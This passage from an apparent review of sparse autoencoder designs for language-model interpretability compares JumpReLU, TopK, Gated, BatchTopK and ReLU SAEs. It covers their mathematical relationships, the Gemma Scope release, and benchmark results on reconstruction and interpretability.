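In DeepMind's tests on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs at equal L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called this "a mild improvement" over existing methods, so much of their argument for JumpReLU was that it is simpler to train.

JumpReLU training directly penalises the number of active latents, so it avoids the side effects of an L1 penalty. It needs no auxiliary loss, whereas the Gated SAE uses one to train its gate and OpenAI's TopK design uses one to revive dead latents. Few JumpReLU latents died, even without an auxiliary loss or resampling. Each latent's activation depends only on its own pre-activation and threshold, while TopK has to find the largest values among all the latents on every token.

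JumpReLU SAEs avoid the sorting that TopK SAEs need, but this saves little time if an approximate search is available. For its own TopK runs, DeepMind used one that was much faster than an exact search and gave similar results. Avoiding the Gated SAE's additional decoder pass is a clearer saving. Both savings matter less when reading activations from disk takes most of the time.

The most general argument for the method is that its substitute slopes make it possible to train on any quantity that depends on which latents are active, even if that quantity changes only in jumps. DeepMind used this to train SAEs towards a chosen L0, which gives the same direct control as setting $k$ in a TopK SAE. It also suggested adding a term to discourage latents that are active on a large share of tokens, which is hard to do in a TopK SAE. An L1 penalty lacks this flexibility because it can only act on the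 strengths of the activations.

Glen Taggart had independently published a similar activation function, ProLU, by the time the Gated SAE appeared. ProLU used a different substitute gradient and did not address the problems of the L1 penalty. In OpenAI's tests, it reconstructed less well than Gated or TopK SAEs. Evidently, how well a threshold works depends on how it is trained.

### Limitations

Rajamanoharan and colleagues listed several limitations, including that JumpReLU adds two settings a ReLU SAE doesn't have, the bandwidth and the initial threshold. DeepMind's defaults worked reliably on other models and layers as long as the activations had the same scaling. The team expected that statistical methods could choose bandwidths better than trial and error.

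The published comparisons cover one language model, Gemma 2 9B, at three layers. The team said early experiments on the Pythia models had given very similar results, but did not publish them. It invited others to repeat the tests on different model families. Both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did.

DeepMind's researchers were also unsure whether their measures of quality were right. The paper includes human and automated ratings of the latents, but it isn't clear how well these predict whether an SAE will help someone trace a computation through a model or control its behaviour. The case for JumpReLU in July 2024 was therefore based on reconstruction and convenience, and DeepMind had no evidence that it was more useful than the alternatives.

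### Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* applied JumpReLU on a much larger scale in August 2024. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make SAE research possible outside large companies, where few people could afford to train a full set. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their largest SAEs on private models. Most work on modern models had looked at a single layer, but following a computation from one layer to the next requires SAEs at every step.

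The release covers every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. Each layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, each in two sizes, which makes 408 SAEs. The release adds others at selected layers, including some for Gemma 2 27B and some with about a million latents. Together, the SAEs have over 30 million latents, although many of these probably duplicate each other. Most sites have several versions with different sparsity levels, and counting these separately gives more than 2,000 SAEs.

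Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had done slightly better than the alternatives and because, unlike TopK, it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. They used the same bandwidth, learning rate and initial threshold for every run, which is good evidence that the new settings don't need much tuning, at least within one family of models. They trained the SAEs on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens, depending on SAE size.

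Training them used more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. A single SAE with 131,072 latents took only 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPU chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. Storage was a bigger challenge, because 8 billion activation vectors from one site in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 terabytes. The team stored about 20 petabytes in total, because keeping the activations for a few months cost far less than computing them again, and several training runs could read the same data at once.

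DeepMind also measured how reconstruction error in the release's JumpReLU SAEs varies with token position. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, the error starts close to zero on the first token of a passage and rises quickly over the next few. On the residual stream, it keeps rising before it levels off. OpenAI had also found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, using SAEs with a fixed $k$. JumpReLU SAEs can activate more latents when there is more to represent, but their error still rises, so a variable L0 doesn't make every position equally easy to reconstruct.

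SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the instruction-tuned version, raising its prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained directly on that version did. The transfer was less complete when measured by squared error. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, researchers can reuse one set of SAEs across versions of a model, which makes training a full set easier to justify.

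Lieberum and colleagues did not test JumpReLU against other designs again for the release. They took the interpretability ratings from the July paper and repeated that there was no agreed, reliable measure of SAE quality. The release influenced the choice between designs mainly by letting anyone download ready-made JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of a capable open model. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU again in Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025.

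## How far the designs are mathematically the same

ReLU, TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs all compute scores for each latent and set the latents that score too low to zero. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described this kind of thresholding as common to the designs that followed the ReLU SAE. Gao and colleagues list three names for the function that zeroes every value below a positive threshold: TRec (from a 2014 paper on autoencoders), JumpReLU and ProLU. The remaining designs differ in where they put the threshold and what they do to the values above it.

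### Two tokens under four rules

Suppose an SAE has four latents, with pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1 on token A and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 on token B. The table shows what four rules do with these values. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced one of the rules, BatchTopK, as a variant of TopK. It keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number kept per token can vary.

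| Rule | Token A | Token B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.26 |
| BatchTopK, four in total | 3.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 |
| ReLU, offset 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.14 |

The error column is calculated by assuming that the pre-activations are the true strengths and that the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The squared error is then the sum of squared differences between the pre-activations and the activations.

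TopK behaves like a threshold that changes from token to token. A threshold between 1.1 and 1.2 would keep the same two latents as TopK on token A, and one between 0.2 and 0.3 would do so on token B. BatchTopK uses a single threshold for both tokens, which can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so here it gives the same result as JumpReLU. The ReLU with an offset keeps the same latents as JumpReLU but lowers each by 0.5.

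TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values, but TopK's error is nine times BatchTopK's because it drops 1.1 on token A and keeps 0.3 on token B. But if each token had two strong latents and two weak ones, both rules would keep the same four values.

Adjusting a ReLU's weights can't turn it into a JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this in the Gated SAE paper with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference still produces scores for its latent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that cuts off at 0 wrongly activates half the time when the feature is absent. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but also subtracts 1 from the scores above it, so a score of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output restores the average but exaggerates the variation,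 because scores of 1.5 and 2.5 become 1 and 3. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the same false activations and leaves the higher scores unchanged.

### Prices and limits

The hard cut-off and the constant subtraction each solve a simple optimisation problem. In each problem, a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has to reproduce a positive value $x$, and using the latent adds a sparsity penalty.

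Under an L0 penalty, leaving the latent off costs $x^2$ in reconstruction error and switching it on costs a flat $\lambda$, so it is worth keeping only if $x^2 > \lambda$. An L1 penalty instead subtracts a constant, which is the cause of shrinkage. The two solutions are

$$a_{\text{L0}} = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \sqrt{\lambda} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad a_{\text{L1}} = \max\left(x - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

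Statisticians call these hard and soft thresholding. An L0 penalty coefficient of 0.25 gives the JumpReLU row of the table, and an L1 penalty coefficient of 1 gives the ReLU row.

TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of penalising them. TopK minimises the error subject to at most $k$ active latents on every token, while BatchTopK only requires an average of $k$ over the batch. A limit also implies a penalty, because there is some $\lambda$ at which an SAE penalised for each active latent would use exactly that many. In the example, BatchTopK's selection is optimal for any L0 penalty between $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$. No single penalty leads to TopK's selection, because dropping 1.1 on token A is optimal only if $\lambda$ is at least $1.1^2 = 1.21$, and keeping 0.3 on token B is optimal only if $\lambda$ is at most 0.09. TopK's implied penalty per latent is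 therefore at least 13 times as large on the token that has more to represent.

*Priors in Time* (2025) makes the same distinction using Lagrange multipliers, the standard name for these implied penalties. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. By this measure, BatchTopK is closer to JumpReLU with an L0 penalty than to TopK, the design it was developed from.

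The practical difference is whether the researcher sets the sparsity penalty or the average number of active latents. To get roughly 16, 32 and 64 active latents in their JumpReLU SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues had to set the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, but to 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. With BatchTopK, they set $k$ to 16, 32 or 64 on both models.

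These results are exact only when the decoder directions are at right angles. In an SAE the directions overlap, so the best set of latents is not always the one with the highest scores. All the designs still apply a cut-off when they run, without checking whether a different combination would fit better.

### From Gated to JumpReLU

After training, the Gated SAE reduces to a simple threshold, although it looks the least like one. One path decides whether a latent is active and another sets its strength, but the two paths share their directions, so the separate gate is redundant.

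For one latent, let $u$ be the result of multiplying the input by the shared weights, before adding any bias. The gate score is $u + b_{\text{gate}}$. The magnitude path computes $m = \rho u + b_{\text{mag}}$, where $\rho$ is the latent's learned positive scale. The gate is open when $u > -b_{\text{gate}}$. Multiplying both sides by $\rho$ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ gives the same condition in terms of $m$:

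$$m > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}} = \theta$$

The latent therefore outputs $m$ when $m$ is above $\theta$ and zero otherwise, which is a JumpReLU with threshold $\theta$. For example, let $\rho = 2$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -0.4$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = -0.2$, so that $\theta = 0.6$. If $u = 0.5$, the gate score is 0.1 and the magnitude is 0.8, which is above the threshold. If $u = 0.35$, the gate score is −0.05 and the magnitude is 0.5, which is below it. The gate and the threshold agree in both cases. (If $\theta$ comes out negative, the ReLU on the magnitude path does the cutting at zero, and the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent.)

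Conversely, any JumpReLU latent can be written as a gated one with $\rho = 1$ and $b_{\text{gate}} = b_{\text{mag}} - \theta$, so the two designs can represent exactly the same SAEs. This would not hold if the two paths had separate weights, because the gate could then depend on a different direction from the one that sets the strength.

The losses are still different. In the single-latent problem, the L1 penalty on the gate score closes the gate for any true value below $\lambda/2$, while the L0 penalty in JumpReLU training drops any value below $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, the Gated SAE keeps a value of 0.8 and the JumpReLU SAE drops it. Using a different $\lambda$ for each design would give them the same cut-off in this problem. When many latents overlap, adjusting $\lambda$ generally can't make the two penalties equivalent, because only the L1 penalty depends on the size of each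 gate score.

### Fixed thresholds for TopK SAEs

Each lab experimented with features of the others' designs. OpenAI's researchers, who would have preferred to constrain only the average L0, replaced the activation function of trained TopK SAEs with a fixed threshold shared by all latents. This turns a TopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE without changing any weights.

The two-token example suggests that this should help, since a common threshold uses the same number of active latents more efficiently, but Gao and colleagues found no gain. When they set the threshold so that the average L0 was below the $k$ used in training, the fixed threshold reconstructed about as well as TopK with the same L0. When the average L0 was above $k$, it did worse, probably because a fixed threshold lets some tokens activate more than $k$ latents, and the SAE never learned to use that many at once.

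Multi-TopK removes most of this difference. It trains the same SAE at two sparsity levels by adding their losses, for example

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, the SAE reconstructs each input during training once from its 32 strongest latents and once from its 128 strongest, and the second error counts an eighth as much as the first. SAEs trained this way worked almost equally well with TopK and with a fixed threshold at all the sparsity levels OpenAI tested. Their error at $k$ itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

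ReLU SAEs also worked equally well with either TopK or a threshold applied after training. Sometimes training one with a weak L1 penalty and adding either rule afterwards worked better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. An SAE can therefore run with a different rule from the one it was trained with, but how well this works depends on the training.

### BatchTopK

Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents per token during training, which is the kind of limit OpenAI preferred. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is otherwise the same as OpenAI's, including the auxiliary term that revives dead latents. Neel Nanda, one of the three authors, had also worked on DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU papers.

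Under the batch rule, whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. This would be awkward in use, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a single threshold for all latents. The threshold is the average, over several batches, of the smallest activation kept in each. In the two-token example, the smallest activation kept is 0.9. A real batch of 4,096 tokens with $k = 32$ keeps 131,072 activations, so the smallest one kept and the largest one dropped are usually almost equal. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all have the same threshold.

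BatchTopK SAEs used only one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed better than TopK SAEs at the same average L0. This fits OpenAI's experience with fixed thresholds, because a variable number of latents seems to help only if the SAE was trained with it.

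*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents that track information over different lengths of time, still uses this combination. It trains with BatchTopK and then runs with a threshold estimated from the training statistics, which it calls an "equivalent thresholded form." The two are only approximately equivalent, because BatchTopK holds the average number of active latents at $k$, while a fixed threshold can let it drift on text that differs from the training data.

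In DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs, including those that Lieberum and colleagues released in Gemma Scope, each latent has its own learned threshold. This is more flexible than BatchTopK's single threshold only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise, the rescaling that lowers a plain L1 penalty can also give every latent the same threshold without changing the SAE's output. For example, halving a latent's encoder weights and bias and doubling the length of its decoder direction turns a threshold of 0.8 into 0.4. When the lengths are fixed, separate thresholds let an SAE use higher thresholds for latents with more interference.

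### Aiming at a chosen L0

DeepMind's researchers moved in the other direction, from a price towards a limit. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried replacing the L0 penalty in JumpReLU training with one that is lowest at a chosen target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

Here $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. Each extra latent lowers the penalty while this number is below the target, but once it is above the target, each one raises the penalty by more than the one before. With $\lambda = 1$, SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B ended up close to their targets and reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

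The JumpReLU paper offered this way to avoid tuning $\lambda$ five months before Bussmann and colleagues described the need to tune it as a major drawback of JumpReLU SAEs. The standard loss does have that drawback.

The target penalty is not quite a limit on the average. As written, it applies to each token separately, so its average over many tokens is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L_0]}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[L_0]}{\left(L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2}$$

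where $L_0$ is the number active on a token. The second term penalises variation between tokens. In the two-token example with a target of 2, TopK's counts of two and two would have no penalty, but BatchTopK's counts of three and one would each have a penalty of $0.25\lambda$, even though they average 2. The penalty is therefore a compromise between TopK's limit per token and BatchTopK's limit on the average. Computing it from the average L0 of the batch would remove the second term.

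### The same function with different training

Two designs that can represent the same SAEs may still learn different ones. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the gradients along the way. DeepMind's comparison of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs comes close to testing this directly, because the two encoders are equivalent and both sets of SAEs were trained on the same language model. The JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better at equal L0 and had a larger number of dense latents.

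Gated SAEs and DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs train the encoder with different gradients. The L1 penalty in a Gated SAE changes the encoder directions, while the sparsity penalty in a JumpReLU SAE trained this way changes only the thresholds. ProLU's weaker results also suggest that the choice of gradient matters.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled a frozen L1 SAE, giving it the same architecture as a Gated SAE, but it gained only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the Gated SAE learned under the new loss rather than from the form of its encoder.

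Two equivalent designs can therefore each represent what the other has learned, but they may not learn the same latents, and a finding about one design's latents may not apply to the other's. Bussmann and colleagues expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the architectures are similar, but they did not test the interpretability of BatchTopK latents. They may well be right, but this needs its own test, since the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs differed even though their architectures were equivalent.

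Two designs could get nearly equal scores even if their dictionaries were very different, and neither dictionary would have to match the features that the language model uses. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values and yet score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

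### The argument from concept geometry

The objection so far is that equivalent designs can train differently. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that some designs are not equivalent even in principle, because each activation function can isolate only concepts arranged in a particular way.

They call the inputs that activate a latent its receptive field, a term from neuroscience. For a latent to stand for a single concept, its receptive field has to include the activation vectors that contain this concept and exclude the rest. The activation function limits the shapes a receptive field can have.

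A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the input's entries is above a cut-off, so its receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its receptive field depends on the other latents. On token A, raising the third pre-activation from 1.1 to 1.3 would switch off the second latent under TopK, but not under JumpReLU. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the input's direction affects which latents TopK selects. Their receptive fields are thus shaped like pyramids with their tips at the origin, which suit concepts that differ in angle. The fixed $k$ adds the assumption that every concept needs the same number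 of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues derive this by treating the activation functions as projections, which replace a vector with the nearest one that meets certain conditions. ReLU returns the nearest vector with no negative entries. TopK returns the nearest one that also has at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a step function, which is a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. In this framework, all SAEs solve the same problem of reconstructing inputs from a sparse code, but each design restricts the codes its encoder can produce.

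Some concepts in language models seem to violate these assumptions. Earlier research had found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth seems to lie along a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues designed two artificial tests based on such differences, one for separability and one for dimension.

The separability test used clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the origin from all the others, but not a cluster close to the origin. The test scored latents with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one that was not separable. TopK SAEs scored about the same on both, but not particularly high on either.

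The test of dimension used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than its dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters and explained 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

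Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. It scores each latent by the distance between the input and a learned point instead of by a weighted sum, and its activations always add up to 1. The number of active latents can vary, and a receptive field can enclose a cluster. In the separability test, SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 on both clusters. It also had the latents that best matched parts of speech in a two-layer language model trained on an artificial grammar, and ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

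These experiments are good evidence that the choice of activation function can determine which concepts an SAE isolates. It is less clear how much this matters for the labs' SAEs, because none of the experiments used a large language model and the SAEs on DINOv2 had only 200 latents. Hindupur and colleagues also focused on mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to one cluster. The superposition hypothesis, which motivated the labs' work, describes activation vectors as sums of many features that are active together. A latent for one feature then has to respond whichever other features are active, so a receptive field that fits tightly around a cluster may be a disadvantage.

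Their argument also groups designs from different labs together. It puts Anthropic's ReLU and DeepMind's JumpReLU in the same category, along with the Gated SAE, which is equivalent to JumpReLU. Only TopK falls outside this category, and it differs in two ways. It has a fixed number of active latents for each input, a constraint that BatchTopK removes. Its receptive fields also aren't half-spaces, but they become half-spaces when a TopK or BatchTopK SAE runs with a fixed threshold.

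*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds on this work and makes a broader distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. In the first group, a reconstruction is a sum of directions with any non-negative strengths. In the second, it is a weighted average of learned points, so it cannot lie outside the region they enclose. SpaDE belongs to the second group because its activations add up to 1. The three labs' ReLU, TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs all belong to the first.

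## What the head-to-head tests found

Equivalent designs can learn different latents, so only experiments can show whether one is better. In the summer of 2024, each lab trained rival designs alongside its own. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty reconstructed activations clearly worse than the newer designs in every test that included them. The newer designs performed similarly, and their ranking changed between tests.

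### The gap between L1 and the newer designs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK, Gated, ProLU and ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, the TopK SAEs had lower error than the ReLU and ProLU SAEs at equal L0, and about the same error as the Gated SAEs. The gap between TopK and ReLU widened as the SAEs grew.

The team also measured how well the language model predicted text when it ran on reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents. TopK did better than every other design, including Gated. Lower reconstruction error explained only part of this advantage, because the model still predicted text better with TopK when a TopK SAE and an SAE of another design had the same error and an L0 of 128. Gao and colleagues concluded that TopK was the best design overall. Their runs on GPT-4 supported this conclusion, although they trusted these less than the runs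 on GPT-2 small.

A new design can look better than the baselines just because its makers tuned it more carefully. OpenAI worked hard to tune its baselines. For the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, it tried four learning rates, five penalty weights and two resampling schedules, and trained for eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens. It tried fewer settings for the Gated SAEs and trained them for six passes. However, the GPT-2 small ReLU SAEs followed Anthropic's 2023 recipe, and OpenAI used the improved penalty of April 2024 only for its GPT-4 baselines.

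In Anthropic's own test, also from June 2024, Gated and TopK SAEs had similar error to each other and much lower error than the L1 recipe it was using at the time, when compared at equal L0. Tuning can't explain their advantage, because Anthropic had put less work into optimizing them than the L1 recipe. For instance, it had not implemented OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents. One of the TopK SAEs in this work had 256,000 latents and reconstructed the activations of an 18-layer language model. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

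The gap also appears in *SAEBench* (2025), a larger comparison that none of the labs ran. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six sparsity levels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in total. The designs were ReLU with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-anneal and Matryoshka. P-anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like L0. Matryoshka SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input.

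Every SAE of a given size was trained on the same data in the same order. The ReLU SAEs recovered the least of the language model's performance. SAEBench has some ties to the labs, since Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda had worked on DeepMind's SAEs and Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic. Those ties give no obvious reason to expect a bias against L1, and the result matches what OpenAI and Anthropic had found.

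### Which newer design reconstructs best

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, leaving out the older L1 SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each SAE. Their main measure was delta LM loss, and they also reported normalized MSE.

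At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs. They sometimes only matched TopK SAEs on the residual stream, but beat them more consistently on MLP and attention outputs.

DeepMind's comparison was reasonably fair to the other designs. DeepMind trained the TopK SAEs with OpenAI's auxiliary loss and the Gated SAEs with two versions of the Gated loss. About 40% of latents died at layer 20 with the original version, but the version with a penalty weighted by decoder norm avoided this. All the designs used the same learning rate, batch size and optimizer settings.

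The team chose one of those settings, momentum, by tuning JumpReLU. Momentum controls how much the optimizer relies on past gradients, and the team had reduced it because this slightly improved JumpReLU's sparsity-fidelity curves. JumpReLU's lead over TopK was also small, and nobody knows whether TopK would have done better with a different momentum value.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. At L0s between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, and only P-anneal and ReLU were clearly behind.

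Several differences in set-up could have reversed the order of TopK and JumpReLU. The SAEBench SAEs had at most half as many latents as DeepMind's, came from a smaller language model, and trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth of DeepMind's total, at about four times the learning rate. A JumpReLU threshold learns only from tokens whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window, so a short run may suit JumpReLU less than TopK. No experiment has tested that explanation. Whatever the cause, the ranking changed with the training set-up, so it is weak evidence that either design is better in general.

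Anthropic reached a similar view in August 2024, after a follow-up test of six SAE variants trained on a medium-sized language model. Its standard SAE used about 260,000 latents and 400 million tokens. Anthropic applied the main change from each outside paper to its own settings instead of copying each recipe in full. The newer variants all beat the L1 design but performed much like each other. Its researchers thought their tests probably could not detect such small differences, and suggested that ease of use, reliability at larger sizes and ease of tracing computations might matter more.

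The follow-up also shows that whether a design choice works well can depend heavily on the rest of the training setup. In February, Anthropic had rejected a tanh-shaped penalty because the resulting latents were hard to interpret. By August, SAEs with this penalty no longer had the problem. Anthropic's best guess was that the April changes to initialization and training had fixed it, but the company had not tested those changes separately.

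### Ratings of the latents

In its June 2024 test, Anthropic also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE they came from. Each latent got a score from 1 to 5 for how consistently its activating text fitted a pattern, and another for how complex the pattern was, from a single token such as an opening bracket to a theme such as feelings of togetherness. Anthropic found no discernible difference between the designs.

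The scorers saw only examples with moderate and strong activations, because weak activations look so different in Gated and TopK SAEs that they would have revealed which design was being scored. The ratings therefore left out the range in which the designs differ most. Anthropic also warned that its error bars were probably too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible latents could change an average a lot.

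DeepMind's human study covered 81 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three sites, three layers and three sparsity levels. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked them whether each latent mostly had a single meaning, and the shares of "yes", "maybe" and "no" were similar for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Each design got 135 ratings, so a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. The study could have detected a large drop in interpretability but could easily have missed a small one.

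Automated ratings cover many more latents. DeepMind had its language model Gemini Flash write explanations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then predict each latent's activations from its explanation. The correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher on average for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but it varied far more between latents of the same design than between designs. Gemini Flash used the same passages to write and test the explanations, although it didn't see the real values when predicting, so a high correlation doesn't show that an explanation would work on new text.

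The automated ratings that include L1 SAEs favour the newer designs more clearly. Anthropic's June test used 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE scored as well as an L1 SAE that had a lower L0 and much higher error, so the newer designs could reconstruct far better without becoming harder to explain. Anthropic noted that the test might favour them, because an SAE with fewer weak activations is easier to predict.

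Gao and colleagues found something similar when they used token patterns to explain latents in GPT-2 small. At the same size and similar L0, the patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK removes many of the stray activations that a simple explanation can't account for.

In August, Anthropic tried two tests that are harder to pass with a vague explanation. In the sorting test, its model Claude 3 Haiku received text that activated two latents, then had to predict which of them a new passage would activate. In the contrastive test, it received two sentences that differed mainly in one concept and had to predict which of them activated a given latent. The newer designs did better than L1 at equal reconstruction error.

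These tests do not settle whether reconstruction is a good guide to interpretability. Anthropic had tried many measures and kept three that improved when an L1 SAE's training loss fell, because it already strongly believed that lower loss meant better latents. The three measures are useful for comparing designs only if that belief is right.

### Does better fidelity bring other benefits?

SAEBench was designed to answer this question, and most of its eight measures don't depend on reconstruction. The table shows how the L1 ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B did on each measure. SCR stands for spurious correlation removal and TPP for targeted probe perturbation.

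| Measure | What it tests | L1 ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | Worst |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent stays active when a more specific one could replace it | Behind all other designs |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact and leave related facts alone | Behind all other designs |
| SCR | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier relying on a misleading cue | Behind all other designs |
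| TPP | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Behind all other designs |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a known concept | Best with one latent, at L0 above 200 |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject and little else | Comparable |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict activity from an explanation | Not clearly behind |

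Absorption is one way sparsity can make latents worse. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with S and another for one particular S word. Both should be active on that word. But if the specific latent's decoder direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay off, and the SAE uses one fewer active latent with no loss of accuracy. This leaves arbitrary gaps in the general latent, which might be active on 95% of words that start with S and inactive on the rest.

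The L1 SAEs did worse on five of the eight measures, so their poor fidelity came with other weaknesses. Among the newer designs, though, lower fidelity did not always come with worse results on other measures. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had only middling fidelity but did best on several measures, including absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. P-anneal SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered.

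P-anneal also did well in *CE-Bench* (2025), where it and TopK had the highest interpretability scores. The benchmark scores interpretability by contrasting how latents respond to different texts. It covers 36 pretrained SAEs of six designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In SAEBench, at low L0, TopK ranked second on fidelity and P-anneal ranked second from last.

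Changing an SAE's size or sparsity (L0) can also change which SAE looks better, even if the activation function stays the same. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption became worse for all designs, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most. A higher L0 improved reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption, while a lower L0 often made latents easier to explain. Karvonen and colleagues suggested an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

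Some results also depended on the language model. On Pythia-160M, the designs followed the same trends in fidelity, but measures based on known concepts showed quite different patterns. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work.

### How much of the difference is noise?

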